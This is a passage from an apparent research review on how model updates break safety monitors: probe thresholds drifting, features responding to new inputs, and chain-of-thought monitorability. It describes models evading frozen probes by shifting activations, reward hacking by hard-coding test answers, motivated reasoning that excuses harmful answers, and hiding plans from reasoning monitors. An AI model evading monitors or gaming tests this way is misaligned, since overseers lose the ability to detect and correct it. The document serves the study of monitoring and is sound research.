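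A narrow fine-tune might disturb a related probe more than a broad release does, because it concentrates on the subject the probe reads. Duan's results for harmful requests and personal data are consistent with this, but those for refusal are not. Shire and Kim tested part of this by training the same Mistral model on either general instructions or safety examples, for the same number of steps, and scoring it with the same frozen probes. The safety training moved the scores of harmless prompts further, but no run met Duan's criteria for failure, averaged over the five probes. The largest fall in AUROC, 0.047, followed safety training on conversations that included some of the test prompts.

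Shire and Kim call the difference between their results and Duan's unexplained, because their experiments do not separate the effects of model, data, task and amount of training. Token position seems the most promising explanation, since both Laubrock's results and the rerun on OLMo-2 point to it. A fairly small experiment could test this by training one set of probes on the last token and another on the average over the user's message, using Duan's fine-tuned models and prompts and keeping the layer and regularization fixed. If the large drops mostly disappeared in the second set, much of the disagreement would come from where the probe reads rather than how much the model changed.

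## Whether the alarm threshold still gives the same error rates

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks prompts, but a working monitor compares each score with a fixed threshold. After an update, a probe can therefore keep its AUROC and still flag fifteen times as many harmless prompts as before, or make only half as many detections. Both have happened with public model releases.

### A shift that leaves AUROC unchanged

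In the cleanest demonstration, *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) created 1,200 artificial examples of 64 numbers each, then altered them in known ways along the direction a probe reads. Some alterations shifted every score by the same amount, and others weakened the signal relative to the noise.

| Alteration | AUROC | Accuracy at the old threshold | Accuracy at a refitted threshold |
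|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.719 |
| Small shift | 0.804 | 0.723 | 0.719 |
| Large shift | 0.804 | 0.550 | 0.719 |
| Signal cut to 0.6 of its strength | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.685 |
| Signal cut to 0.3 of its strength | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.635 |
| Shift, and signal cut to 0.6 | 0.759 | 0.648 | 0.685 |

After the large shift, the monitor is barely more accurate than guessing, although its AUROC is unchanged. Refitting the threshold recovers 91% of the accuracy lost to that shift, measured against a retrained probe, but only 17% and 37% of the accuracy lost in the two cases where the signal weakened. AUROC falls when the signal weakens, but an operator can't tell from that fall alone whether the scores have also shifted.

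Varshney suggests plotting the new scores against the old ones for the same prompts and fitting a line. A pure shift gives a slope of 1, because every score has moved by the same amount. The weakened signals gave slopes of 0.69 and 0.45.

These examples show what could happen but don't measure how often it does. They matter for quantization, which Duan found does little harm to a probe's ranking, because some quantization methods add a constant offset to each position in the activation. Such offsets can shift the scores without changing AUROC. Duan reports no false-positive rate at a frozen threshold, and the public releases described below do not include a quantized model. The nearest evidence concerns pruning. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 submission, *Frozen input-harm probes under compression*, in which a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after pruning set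 two of every four weights to zero.

### Sixteen public updates

For each model in their study, Shire and Kim trained five probes to detect harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold so that at most 1% of the harmless prompts in a calibration sample scored at or above it, then ran the same prompts through the updated model with the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second set of prompts as well, which gave 18 combinations of update and prompt set. They redrew the split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results.

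The first phase covered seven updates to base models. Six turned the base model into its developer's chat model, and the seventh replaced one base model with a newer version. The prompts came from WildGuardMix and from Aegis 2.0, another public collection with safety labels.

| Update | Prompts | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection before | Detection after | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
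| Mistral-7B to chat | Aegis | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | −0.006 |
| Mistral-7B to chat | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71% | 89% | −0.004 |
| Gemma-2-9B to chat | Aegis | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B to chat | Aegis | 2.4 | 42% | 54% | +0.005 |
| Llama-3-8B to chat | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 70% | 80% | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to chat | Aegis | 2.2 | 41% | 54% | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to chat | Aegis | 1.6 | 37% | 43% | +0.004 |
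| OLMo-2-7B to chat | Aegis | 3.1 | 38% | 57% | +0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | Aegis | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.000 |

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cells, so by the study's definition the monitor failed closed in all but the Qwen case. The largest rise took the average rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher than these averages imply because it is the mean of the ratios from each redraw.) At these rates, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day would go from about 10,100 false alarms a day to 151,200. AUROC had risen in five of the eight failures, so an operator who checked only AUROC would have concluded that the update had improved the monitor.

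Detection rose in every cell that failed closed, but lowering the threshold on the old model would also have raised it, with a similar increase in false alarms. When the threshold is reset for 1% false positives, the probe on the updated Mistral model catches 35% of the harmful Aegis prompts, slightly fewer than the 40% it caught before the update. The 79% detection rate at the old threshold comes entirely from the extra flagging.

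For the second phase, Shire and Kim fixed a rule for choosing the updates before they had any of the evaluation scores. Eight of the nine updates start from a model that has already had some post-training, and all nine use WildGuardMix prompts.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection before | Detection after | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% | −0.004 |
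| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77% | 84% | −0.001 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 74% | 70% | −0.004 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% | 74% | −0.001 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised stage | 5.9 | 71% | 90% | +0.003 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference stage | 1.05 | 83% | 84% | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B, preference to final stage | 1.06 | 83% | 84% | 0.000 |
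| Tulu-3-8B, supervised to preference stage | 0.78 | 83% | 78% | −0.001 |
| Tulu-3-8B, preference to final stage | 0.91 | 83% | 81% | 0.000 |

The monitor became too strict in two cases and too permissive in one. The permissive failure is probably more dangerous. After Mistral-7B-Instruct moved from v0.1 to v0.2, the probe flagged about an eighteenth as many harmless prompts, but its detection rate also fell from 0.738 to 0.365. AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. On traffic that is almost all harmless, the number of daily alarms would drop by more than 90%, which an operator might welcome as a fix for false alarms.

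If the scores were normally distributed, both Mistral results would correspond to a shift of about one standard deviation, upwards in the base-to-chat update and downwards from v0.1 to v0.2. In each case the harmful scores moved about as far as the harmless ones, so the ranking hardly changed. The v0.2 release also changed how the model encodes word positions and removed a limit on how far back its attention reaches. The study doesn't separate the effect of those settings from the effect of the new weights.

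Within OLMo-2, the supervised stage caused almost all of the damage. It also caused the largest change in the work on probe directions. *The base case*, an anonymous submission that follows probes through the training of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, reports something similar for thresholds. According to Shire and Kim, it trained probes at the base and post-training stages, set each threshold for 5% false positives, and applied the frozen probes to the other stages and to fine-tunes of the final model. The rankings persisted but the error rates drifted, and they drifted less after updates to an already post-trained model than after updates to the base model. The submission adds a second set of measurements, on different models and with a looser false-positive target. It became public in October 2026 and was still under review.

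### How much the result depends on the target and the prompts

With 1,000 calibration prompts, a 1% threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. A different sample would give a different threshold, so even the old model seldom gives exactly 1% on new prompts. Shire and Kim therefore also checked whether each frozen threshold missed its target by more after the update than before. Of the seven first-phase updates on Aegis prompts, only the Mistral and Gemma updates clearly made the miss larger. The count of eight out of nine makes the smaller doublings look more certain than they are.

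At a 5% target, only five of the 18 cells fail closed, one fails open and 12 stay within the cutoffs, mostly because some ratios fell from slightly above 2 to slightly below it. But six of the seven Aegis updates now miss their target by clearly more than the old model did. This could be partly because the old model's own misses are smaller at 5%, but Shire and Kim found that this doesn't explain the whole difference, and they offer no other explanation. An operator therefore can't safely infer the effect at one target rate from a test at another.

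The change in the false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless prompts are tested. The researchers ran the frozen probes on XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about killing a Python process. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of these prompts, although its rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only 17%. In the Mistral base-to-chat update, a probe at layer 16 went from flagging 5% of the safe XSTest prompts to flagging 48%. A monitor's average false-alarm rate can therefore stay close to its target while its rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous rises sharply.

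A nonlinear probe did not avoid the problem. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network in the nine first-phase cells, the network failed closed in seven, compared with eight for the linear probe. Its change in false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the linear probe's in every cell.

### A model with two numbers

Most of these changes follow from two properties of the harmless scores, their mean and their standard deviation. The two-moment model of Shire and Kim adjusts the old scores to the new mean and spread and counts how many then reach the threshold T. Write μ and σ for the old mean and standard deviation, and μ′ and σ′ for the new ones. An adjusted score reaches T exactly when the old score reaches

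T* = μ + (T − μ′) × σ / σ′

so the update has the same effect on the false-positive rate as moving the threshold from T to T* on the old model. Suppose T = 2.33 and the harmless scores go from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Then T* is about 1.53, and for normally distributed scores the rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. The shift in the mean alone would give only 3.4%.

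Shire and Kim tested the model on several layers for each update. They compared the modelled change in the false-positive rate with the measured change on the same test prompts, and counted the cells where the two agreed within a factor of 1.5. A cell "moved" if its measured rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Cells | Agreement using mean and spread | Agreement using the mean only |
|---|---|---|
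| First phase, the 120 that moved | 86% | 27% |
| Second phase, all 63 | 90.5% | 73% |
| Second phase, the 22 that moved | 77% | 41% |

The second-phase figure of 90.5% is the strongest evidence because the researchers recorded their prediction of at least 80% in their own repository before seeing any evaluation scores from that phase. But 41 of the 63 cells hardly moved, and a model that predicts little change will fit those easily. Agreement was 77% on the 22 that did move. The comparison with the mean-only version is therefore more informative than either figure alone. An update usually changes both the mean and spread of the harmless scores, so subtracting a constant from every score would often leave the error rate wrong.

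The model is less reliable when scores fall. In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim artificially shifted the updated activations, upwards in some runs and downwards in others. The model's predicted rate matched the measured rate in only 66% of runs, and all the mismatches followed downward shifts. After a downward shift, so few harmless prompts reach the threshold that the measured rate may depend on one or two of them. The model may therefore be a poor guide in fail-open cases, where accurate predictions would be most valuable.

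### Safety training against general training

Public releases differ in too many ways to show which kind of training moves a threshold most. The LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B allow a fairer comparison because they differed only in their training text, which was either general instructions from Alpaca or safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF or HH-harmless.

After 25 steps of training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the false-positive rate missed its 1% target by an average factor of about 10 across the layers tested, compared with about 1.6 after 25 steps on Alpaca. At 100 steps the factors were 4.6 and 1.4, and the gap remained at 400. At the worst layer after 25 steps, the rate was 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF and 1.6 times with Alpaca. HH-harmless did slightly more damage than PKU-SafeRLHF at 25 and 100 steps, but its conversations contained some of the test prompts, so PKU-SafeRLHF is the better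 comparison.

The direction of the shift seems to explain much of the difference. Safety training moved the average harmless activation further, and moved it towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. With PKU-SafeRLHF, the cosine between this movement and the probe's weights was between 0.035 and 0.046 at the layer the researchers had chosen. Only about one random direction in 40 would have a cosine of 0.035 or higher. With Alpaca, the cosine was no larger than expected by chance. Shire and Kim present this explanation as an interpretation because they did not vary the direction separately from the training text.

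Damage was largest after 25 steps for all three sets of text, although they had predicted that it would grow with more training. The average activation had also moved furthest at 25 steps. An operator therefore can't assume that a very short fine-tune is safe for the threshold. Each result comes from a single training run, so a repeat with another random seed might change the figures noticeably.

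For the owner of a safety monitor this is an awkward finding, because developers have good reason to give a model extra safety training.

### What the 18 cells leave open

Shire and Kim's data can't show whether updating a base model is riskier for a threshold than updating a chat model. The threshold failed in eight of nine cases in the first phase and three of nine in the second, but the kind of update, the prompt format and the phase all changed together. In the first phase, both models read the bare prompt, and the probe averaged over all of it. In the second, the chat models read the prompt inside their usual chat format, and the probe averaged over only the user's words. *The base case* does suggest that updating a base model is riskier.

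The probe's setup can reverse the direction of failure. Three second-phase updates changed the text around the prompt as well as the weights. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes on the last token, and chose the layer and regularization again, the results for all three changed. The Llama update went from failing closed to failing open, the Qwen update went from no failure to failing open, and the first OLMo-2 update no longer failed. No second-phase update failed closed in the repeat. It is therefore misleading to say that a release "fails closed" without specifying the probe.

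Hardware differences probably don't explain the large changes. Running identical Mistral weights on two types of processor changed the average false-positive ratio by less than 0.3% at every layer, though the researchers checked only this model.

Other limits affect how far the results generalize. All the models have published weights and at most 9 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the models behind the largest commercial services. The researchers chose the first-phase updates, where most of the damage occurred, without a written rule, and they set the cutoffs for failing open and closed after seeing some scores. The single fail-open case proves that such a failure can happen in an ordinary release, but it is not enough to estimate how common such failures are.

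### Thresholds that miss their target without an update

A threshold can also be wrong when the model has not changed. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds on one sample of cases and measured the alarm rates on another, with the same model throughout. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads tool results that contain planted instructions. The probe's task was to predict whether the agent would follow them.

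A threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% gave a rate of 18.7% (14 of 75 cases). Gao calculates that sampling alone would produce a gap this large less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed in kind from the calibration cases. On a set of high-stakes prompts, a 10% threshold gave a rate of only 2%, partly because Gao's method builds in a safety margin. An unexpected alarm rate after an update is therefore not enough to show that the update caused it. Shire and Kim avoid this problem by scoring the same prompts on both models, and they found that the threshold was on target for the old Mistral model, at 1.01%.

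Gao also found that a probe can rank cases well and still have a useless threshold. One AgentDojo probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms. In another test, on predicting refusals, Gao retrained a probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold its detection rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory and used test data Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt at 5% made detection worse.

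A small calibration sample limits how low a false-alarm rate an operator can guarantee. Suppose the operator sets the threshold just above the highest of m harmless scores. If all m scores miss the top 1% of harmless cases, the false-alarm rate can exceed 1%. The probability of this is 0.99 to the power m, which drops below 5% only when m reaches 299. For a false-alarm target of 5%, 59 cases are enough. One of Gao's tests had 23, so the procedure set no threshold.

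The error rate per prompt may also differ from the rate that users experience. Gao counts alarms per task, because one alarm can be enough to stop the task or send it to a reviewer. If a harmless task gives the monitor ten independent chances to raise an alarm at 5% each, the probability of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. In the Mistral result, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% per prompt before the update to 15.12% after it. By the same calculation, the share of harmless ten-prompt conversations that trigger an alarm would rise from about 10% to about 81%. The real figures would be lower, because prompts in one conversation tend to resemble each other.

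## When training changes what the model's own concept covers

An owner can reset a threshold or refit a probe as long as the updated model still separates the same cases. But training can change which cases the model groups together, and the old labels then describe a distinction the model no longer makes.

Suppose a language model answers buyers' questions for a used-car dealer, and a probe raises an alarm when the model represents its own reply as deceptive. The probe's developers trained it on replies that people had labelled, and it reliably flagged lies about a car's mileage and replies that omitted a known fault. The dealer then trains the model further, rewarding it for each sale. Afterwards the model treats omitting a fault as ordinary bargaining, much as it always treated omitting what the dealer paid for the car. The probe still flags lies about mileage, which the model still represents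 as deceptive, but the probe's score stays low when the model omits a worn gearbox.

There is a good case for calling the probe broken, because the dealer's compliance officer installed it to find replies that mislead customers. The people who labelled the examples would still call the gearbox reply deceptive, and the buyer loses as much money as before. If a signal means what its consumer takes it to indicate, this is semantic drift, and the monitor now misses one kind of deception.

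One could also say that the probe is still accurate but no longer useful. It only reads the model's activations, and a low score correctly indicates that the model no longer represents the omission as deceptive. A researcher who wanted to know whether the model was knowingly misleading buyers would get the right answer, so on this view it is wrong to call the probe broken.

The original training examples can't settle the matter. The people and the model agreed about every example, so labels based on either judgement would have produced the same probe. Their judgements began to differ only after the update. The first view is the practical one for the compliance officer, because the monitor is there to keep customers from being misled. The second view matters when somebody tries to repair the monitor.

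### Encoding change and concept change

A concept change alters which cases the model's concept covers. It differs from an encoding change, in which the model draws the same distinction but represents it differently, perhaps in another direction or with all its activations shifted.

| | Encoding change | Concept change |
|---|---|---|
| What the update alters | How the activations represent deception | Which acts the model groups with deception |
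| Frozen probe | Scores may move for every kind of reply | Scores move mainly for the regrouped acts |
| Probe refitted on the old labels | Detects the same acts as before | Misses the regrouped acts, or detects them by some other feature |

Refitting the probe on the old labels fully repairs it only if the encoding alone has changed. If the concept has changed, the gearbox replies may be mixed in with the honest ones, so that no choice of weights can separate them. Or the new probe may detect a correlated feature, such as whether the car has a fault. It would then flag the gearbox replies again, which might satisfy the compliance officer, but it might also flag replies that disclose the fault.

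To tell the two kinds of change apart, the developers could train a new probe on only mileage lies and honest replies, then use it to score the disputed gearbox replies. These should score as deceptive if the update changed only the encoding, and like honest replies if it changed the concept. The developers would first have to run the same test on the old model, to check that a probe trained on mileage lies recognized omissions before the update. The published evidence is less direct than this test would be.

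### A probe that fails although the distinction survives

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives the clearest example of an encoding change. It uses probes as a training signal to make models safer. For the tests on harmful requests, the researchers started with a Llama model whose refusals they had removed and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. A probe scored each model's answers for harmfulness, and training pushed the scores down while a second term in the training objective limited changes to the model's ordinary answers.

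When the probe was frozen, its penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much usable harmful content an answer contains, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. Training had shifted the activations for both harmful and harmless answers along the direction of the probe's weights, until both groups lay on the side that the probe classifies as harmless.

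After training, the models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless text, although the frozen probe no longer detected it. A new linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 on the trained Mistral model and 0.90 on the trained Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference, reports the same shift. Its method is so similar that it is probably an earlier version of the same work, which would make it weak independent confirmation.

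Ordinary updates do not train against the monitor, so this experiment can't show how often they cause such a failure. But a similar pattern appeared when Mistral-7B-Instruct moved from v0.1 to v0.2. Harmful and harmless scores fell together, and detection halved, although nobody had trained the model against the probe. A model can also learn to conceal misbehaviour from a monitor, in which case a low score is no evidence of good behaviour.

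### A bomb request reread as a recipe

In the other version of the experiment, the researchers refitted the probe after every training step. The models could no longer lower their scores just by shifting all their activations, and their answers became much less harmful. The refitted probe's direction turned by up to about 90° during training, so the encoding had changed a great deal.

At the checkpoints the researchers selected, though, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they changed the subject, gave answers that looked helpful but contained nothing usable, or produced broken text. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" can be a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

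This looks like a concept change, since the answer treats the request as a question about cooking. There is some evidence against that reading, because when the researchers ran a newly fitted probe over a harmless recipe of this kind, the word "bomb" scored highest. But "bomb" appears in a lot of harmful text, so a probe might score it highly whatever the model took the request to mean. The new probes also learned from stored answers that people had labelled, so their AUROC shows that the trained models still distinguish harmful from harmless text when they process it, but not how they classify the user's request.

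A simpler explanation is that the training penalized harmful text without specifying what to write instead, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Writing a recipe is one way to avoid the penalty, so a model could learn to answer such requests with recipes while still representing the same requests as dangerous.

The same study trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, against probes for dishonesty. Its score on the MASK honesty benchmark rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. MASK counts an answer as dishonest if it contradicts what the model states as its belief when it isn't pressured to lie. A model could therefore improve its score by changing its beliefs to match its answers, as the car dealer's model did with omissions. The published example suggests that this model changed its answers instead. When a user demanded an article proving that Tyrannosaurus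 rex never existed, the original model wrote one, while the trained model insisted that the animal was real.

The researchers conclude that training against probes need not make a model harder to monitor. New dishonesty probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on text like their training examples. On MASK they reached 0.69 to 0.72, but probing the untrained model had given only 0.73, so there was little monitoring ability to lose.

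### Old features that respond to new inputs

A monitor can also read a feature, a direction in the activations that researchers associate with a recognizable subject such as Python programming. To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained such dictionaries on six base models and applied them unchanged to the corresponding chat models. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time.

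The old dictionaries still worked after the update. Their reconstruction of the activations became only 7% to 8% worse, mostly because the test text changed to chat conversations. Switching to the chat model added 2% to 3%. The update therefore seems to have preserved the set of features.

However, the features responded to different inputs. The researchers examined the roughly 13% to 17% of tokens whose base and chat activations differed substantially. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. This ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share between 18 and 67 of them.

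Some of this turnover may be harmless, because a dictionary of that size may contain several entries for nearly the same thing, and a small change in the activation could replace one with another. Galichin and colleagues therefore also tested whether the change affected behaviour, using refusals by Gemma-2-2B.

Researchers selected the 64 features in the base model, and the 64 in the chat model, that responded most strongly to harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only five features appeared in both sets. They then used each set to estimate the direction that controls refusal. Removing the estimate based on the chat model's features from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe answers from nearly 100% to about 10%, while removing the estimate based on the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%. The chat model's refusals therefore depend largely on features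 that were not among the 64 selected in the base model.

For a monitor attached to one of these features, this is semantic drift, much like Knight's reused flag. The feature keeps its direction and format but now responds to different inputs. A dashboard that still labelled it with its old subject would mislead.

The model's concept of harm may not have changed. Refusal is mostly a new behaviour that chat training adds, and the work on public releases found that probes trained on base models usually still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones in the chat versions. The model may have already recognized the same harmful requests before chat training, then learned to respond to them through other features. Part of the low overlap could also come from the prompt format, because base models have no chat template and the researchers had to read a different token. The causal test covers only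 one behaviour in one small model.

### Do models change which acts they treat as acceptable?

The car dealer's example depends on reinforcement learning changing what a model counts as wrong. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, provide some evidence of such a change from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, a list of rules including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests written in a particular style.

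The models with the constitution were slower than the original model to learn to give harmful answers, but by the end of training they gave them nearly as often. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not cover the request, in one case because the weapon was "just a small weapon". After the same reinforcement learning, the original model reasoned this way before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. Reminding the models of their constitution did not restore their earlier refusal rate, so forgetting the rules can't be the whole explanation.

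Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model argues for a conclusion it was already inclined to reach. It could also be read as a concept change in which "serious harm" no longer covers small weapons, but the training setup supports the first interpretation. Training penalized harmful answers to the same requests in plain wording, so the models learned an exception for one style of request. A general change in what counts as harm should not depend so much on style. A harm probe might well have kept flagging these requests, but the finding is based on written reasoning, not activations.

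A model can also talk as if its concept has changed when it has hardly changed. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to teach Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that reward hacking is acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for instance by making a program exit before any test can fail. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described the practice as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses.

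The training had the intended effect on every behavioural measure. The model spoke well of reward hacking when asked directly, applied the idea to related tasks, defended it in debates, and rated its own hacked solutions more favourably than before.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to hack. Earlier work had found that models that learn to hack often become misaligned in unrelated ways, such as cooperating with malicious users. This should not have happened if the model had really come to treat hacking as acceptable, and it did not happen when the researchers stated in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable. But the model trained on the documents became more misaligned than one that had never seen them, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

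Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents changed what the model says about hacking without breaking its older association between hacking and bad behaviour. In a control experiment, similar documents did create a new association that shaped later training, so the method can work. The result comes from one model and one kind of belief, but it gives reason not to rely on a questionnaire alone to detect a concept change. The updated model would have approved of reward hacking in almost any interview, and only further training showed that the old association had survived.

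Probes might not have settled the question either. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work in which beliefs implanted by such documents often had internal representations similar to those of genuine knowledge. A belief probe could therefore give the same reading for a shallow belief as for a deep one.

### Harm recognized, refusal lost

Sometimes neither the encoding nor the concept changes enough to affect a probe, but the model stops acting on the distinction. Shire and Kim describe such a result in *Frozen input-harm probes under compression*, the anonymous submission that also found fewer flags after pruning. According to them, even if a probe keeps its AUROC on a compressed model, the model may no longer refuse harmful requests.

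Suppose a company compresses its model to save memory, then runs its harm probe on a few hundred labelled prompts and gets the same AUROC as before. This result shows that the activations still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but not that the model still refuses the harmful ones. If the compression has damaged whatever turns this information into a refusal, the model may answer a dangerous request even though its activations still mark the request as harmful. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites earlier evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, which would explain how one could be damaged while the other stays intact.

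A related experiment changes the input instead of the model, so it does not count as an update under the definition used here. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) describes a method that compresses a prompt before passing it to the model. A refusal probe gave high scores to harmful prompts in their full form. After compression, the same prompts kept their content but had negative scores, close to those of prompts that the model does not refuse. This shows the same separation between what a prompt is about and whether the model refuses it.

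Owners who test refusal directly can mistake incoherent answers for safer ones. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the safety of a model's answers changed sharply between 30% and 50% pruning. At 50%, the model gave fewer harmful answers, but mainly because many more of its answers were incoherent. A test that counted only harmful answers would have recorded an improvement. Four-bit quantization preserved genuine refusals better, and only 1.9% of outputs were incoherent.

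In these cases, the probe may still work as a filter that blocks harmful requests before the model answers, but it has become misleading as evidence that the model itself is safe.

### What the probe measured in the first place

All of this assumes that the probe originally detected the model's concept and not a correlated cue. The car dealer's probe, for example, might have learned to detect conversations about faulty cars instead.

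In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, a paper for ICML 2026, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether internal signals can warn of a harmful action before the model takes it. They report negative results from three model families.

The first signal was a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from its base model, with an AUROC of 1.000. But it was useless as a warning, because it never crossed its threshold in 143 contexts recorded just before the model's turn or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe answer already begun.

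Probes on a Llama model identified a prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another showed no gain in five of the six combinations.

The third test used directions for emotions in a Gemma model, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The directions made sense as descriptions of emotion, and adding them to the activations influenced what the model did. But when Fomin and colleagues compared this effect with that of directions for unrelated subjects, such as cats and the weather, it looked less specific.

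These results show that a probe can have a nearly perfect AUROC without measuring what its owner wants to measure. They don't show that every probe detects only the situation, because they concern the demanding task of predicting an action before it happens, which a filter for harmful prompts doesn't need to do.

Removing a direction is another way to check whether the model uses it. The blog post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* describes directions for refusal and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), extracted by two methods for each of four combinations of model and behaviour. All eight directions could be used to detect the behaviour, and strengthening them increased it, but removing them clearly suppressed it in only four cases. In the other four, the model may have been producing the behaviour through another mechanism, which an update could change without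 affecting the probe.

A probe that detects the situation may be less affected by an update than one that detects the model's concept. If the dealer's probe had learned to recognize conversations about faulty cars, it would have kept flagging the gearbox replies after the model stopped representing them as deceptive. Its stable scores would have looked like evidence that the model still represented such omissions as deceptive.

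The same goes for a probe that relies on alarming words, as Tsatsos's probes may partly have done. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports results from attacks that fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on a few examples. A frozen harm probe kept an AUROC of 0.824 to 0.942 across four layers and three runs, while a classifier that used only the words of the prompt scored 0.813. The probe's lowest score was barely higher than that, so its AUROC alone does not establish that the model's representation of harm largely survived.

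## Written reasoning and stated confidence as signals that change between releases

Some monitors read what a model writes instead of its activations. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The monitor is usually a second language model that searches this text for signs of behavior such as cheating or deception. It needs no probe weights or labelled activations, and people can check its findings by reading the same text.

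In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called monitoring a model's written reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released a model whose reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### What the monitor assumes

Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that sorts lists, and three automatic tests decide whether it succeeds. The agent writes in its reasoning that it can store the three expected answers and skip the sorting, and a monitor that reads the reasoning flags this. The monitor's owner assumes that an agent has to work out such a plan in writing, and that the words have their ordinary meaning. If both assumptions hold, a chain of thought with no such plan indicates an honest solution.

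After an update, the agent might take the same shortcut without writing out the plan. Its reasoning would still be fluent English about sorting, so the monitor would flag nothing. This would be semantic drift, because the absence of a written plan used to indicate honest work and would now indicate very little.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. During reinforcement learning, the developer does not penalise the model for what it writes there, so the model has no incentive to leave things out. Training also favours reasoning that helps produce a high-reward answer, so the written reasoning should contain steps that the answer depends on.

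Neither reason guarantees a complete report, because a step can help the model reach an answer without mentioning everything that influenced it. OpenAI also lists ways training could weaken the link. Length limits give a model an incentive to reason less. Even if nobody grades the text, a model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-reward answers. Random variation during training could change what it writes. A larger model also does more computation per token, so it can do more of the work in its activations. The text could remain just as fluent despite these changes.

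### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Measured monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a comparison between releases has to use the same monitor. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds, with 24 test environments in total.

| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to find |
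|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and see whether its behaviour changes | Evidence in the reasoning that the change influenced the model |
| Process | Choose a task with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | Choose a task whose output has a property they can measure reliably, such as whether code exploits its tests | Whether the output has that property |

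The plotted score, G-mean², is the true-positive rate multiplied by the share of negative cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and wrongly flags 10% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

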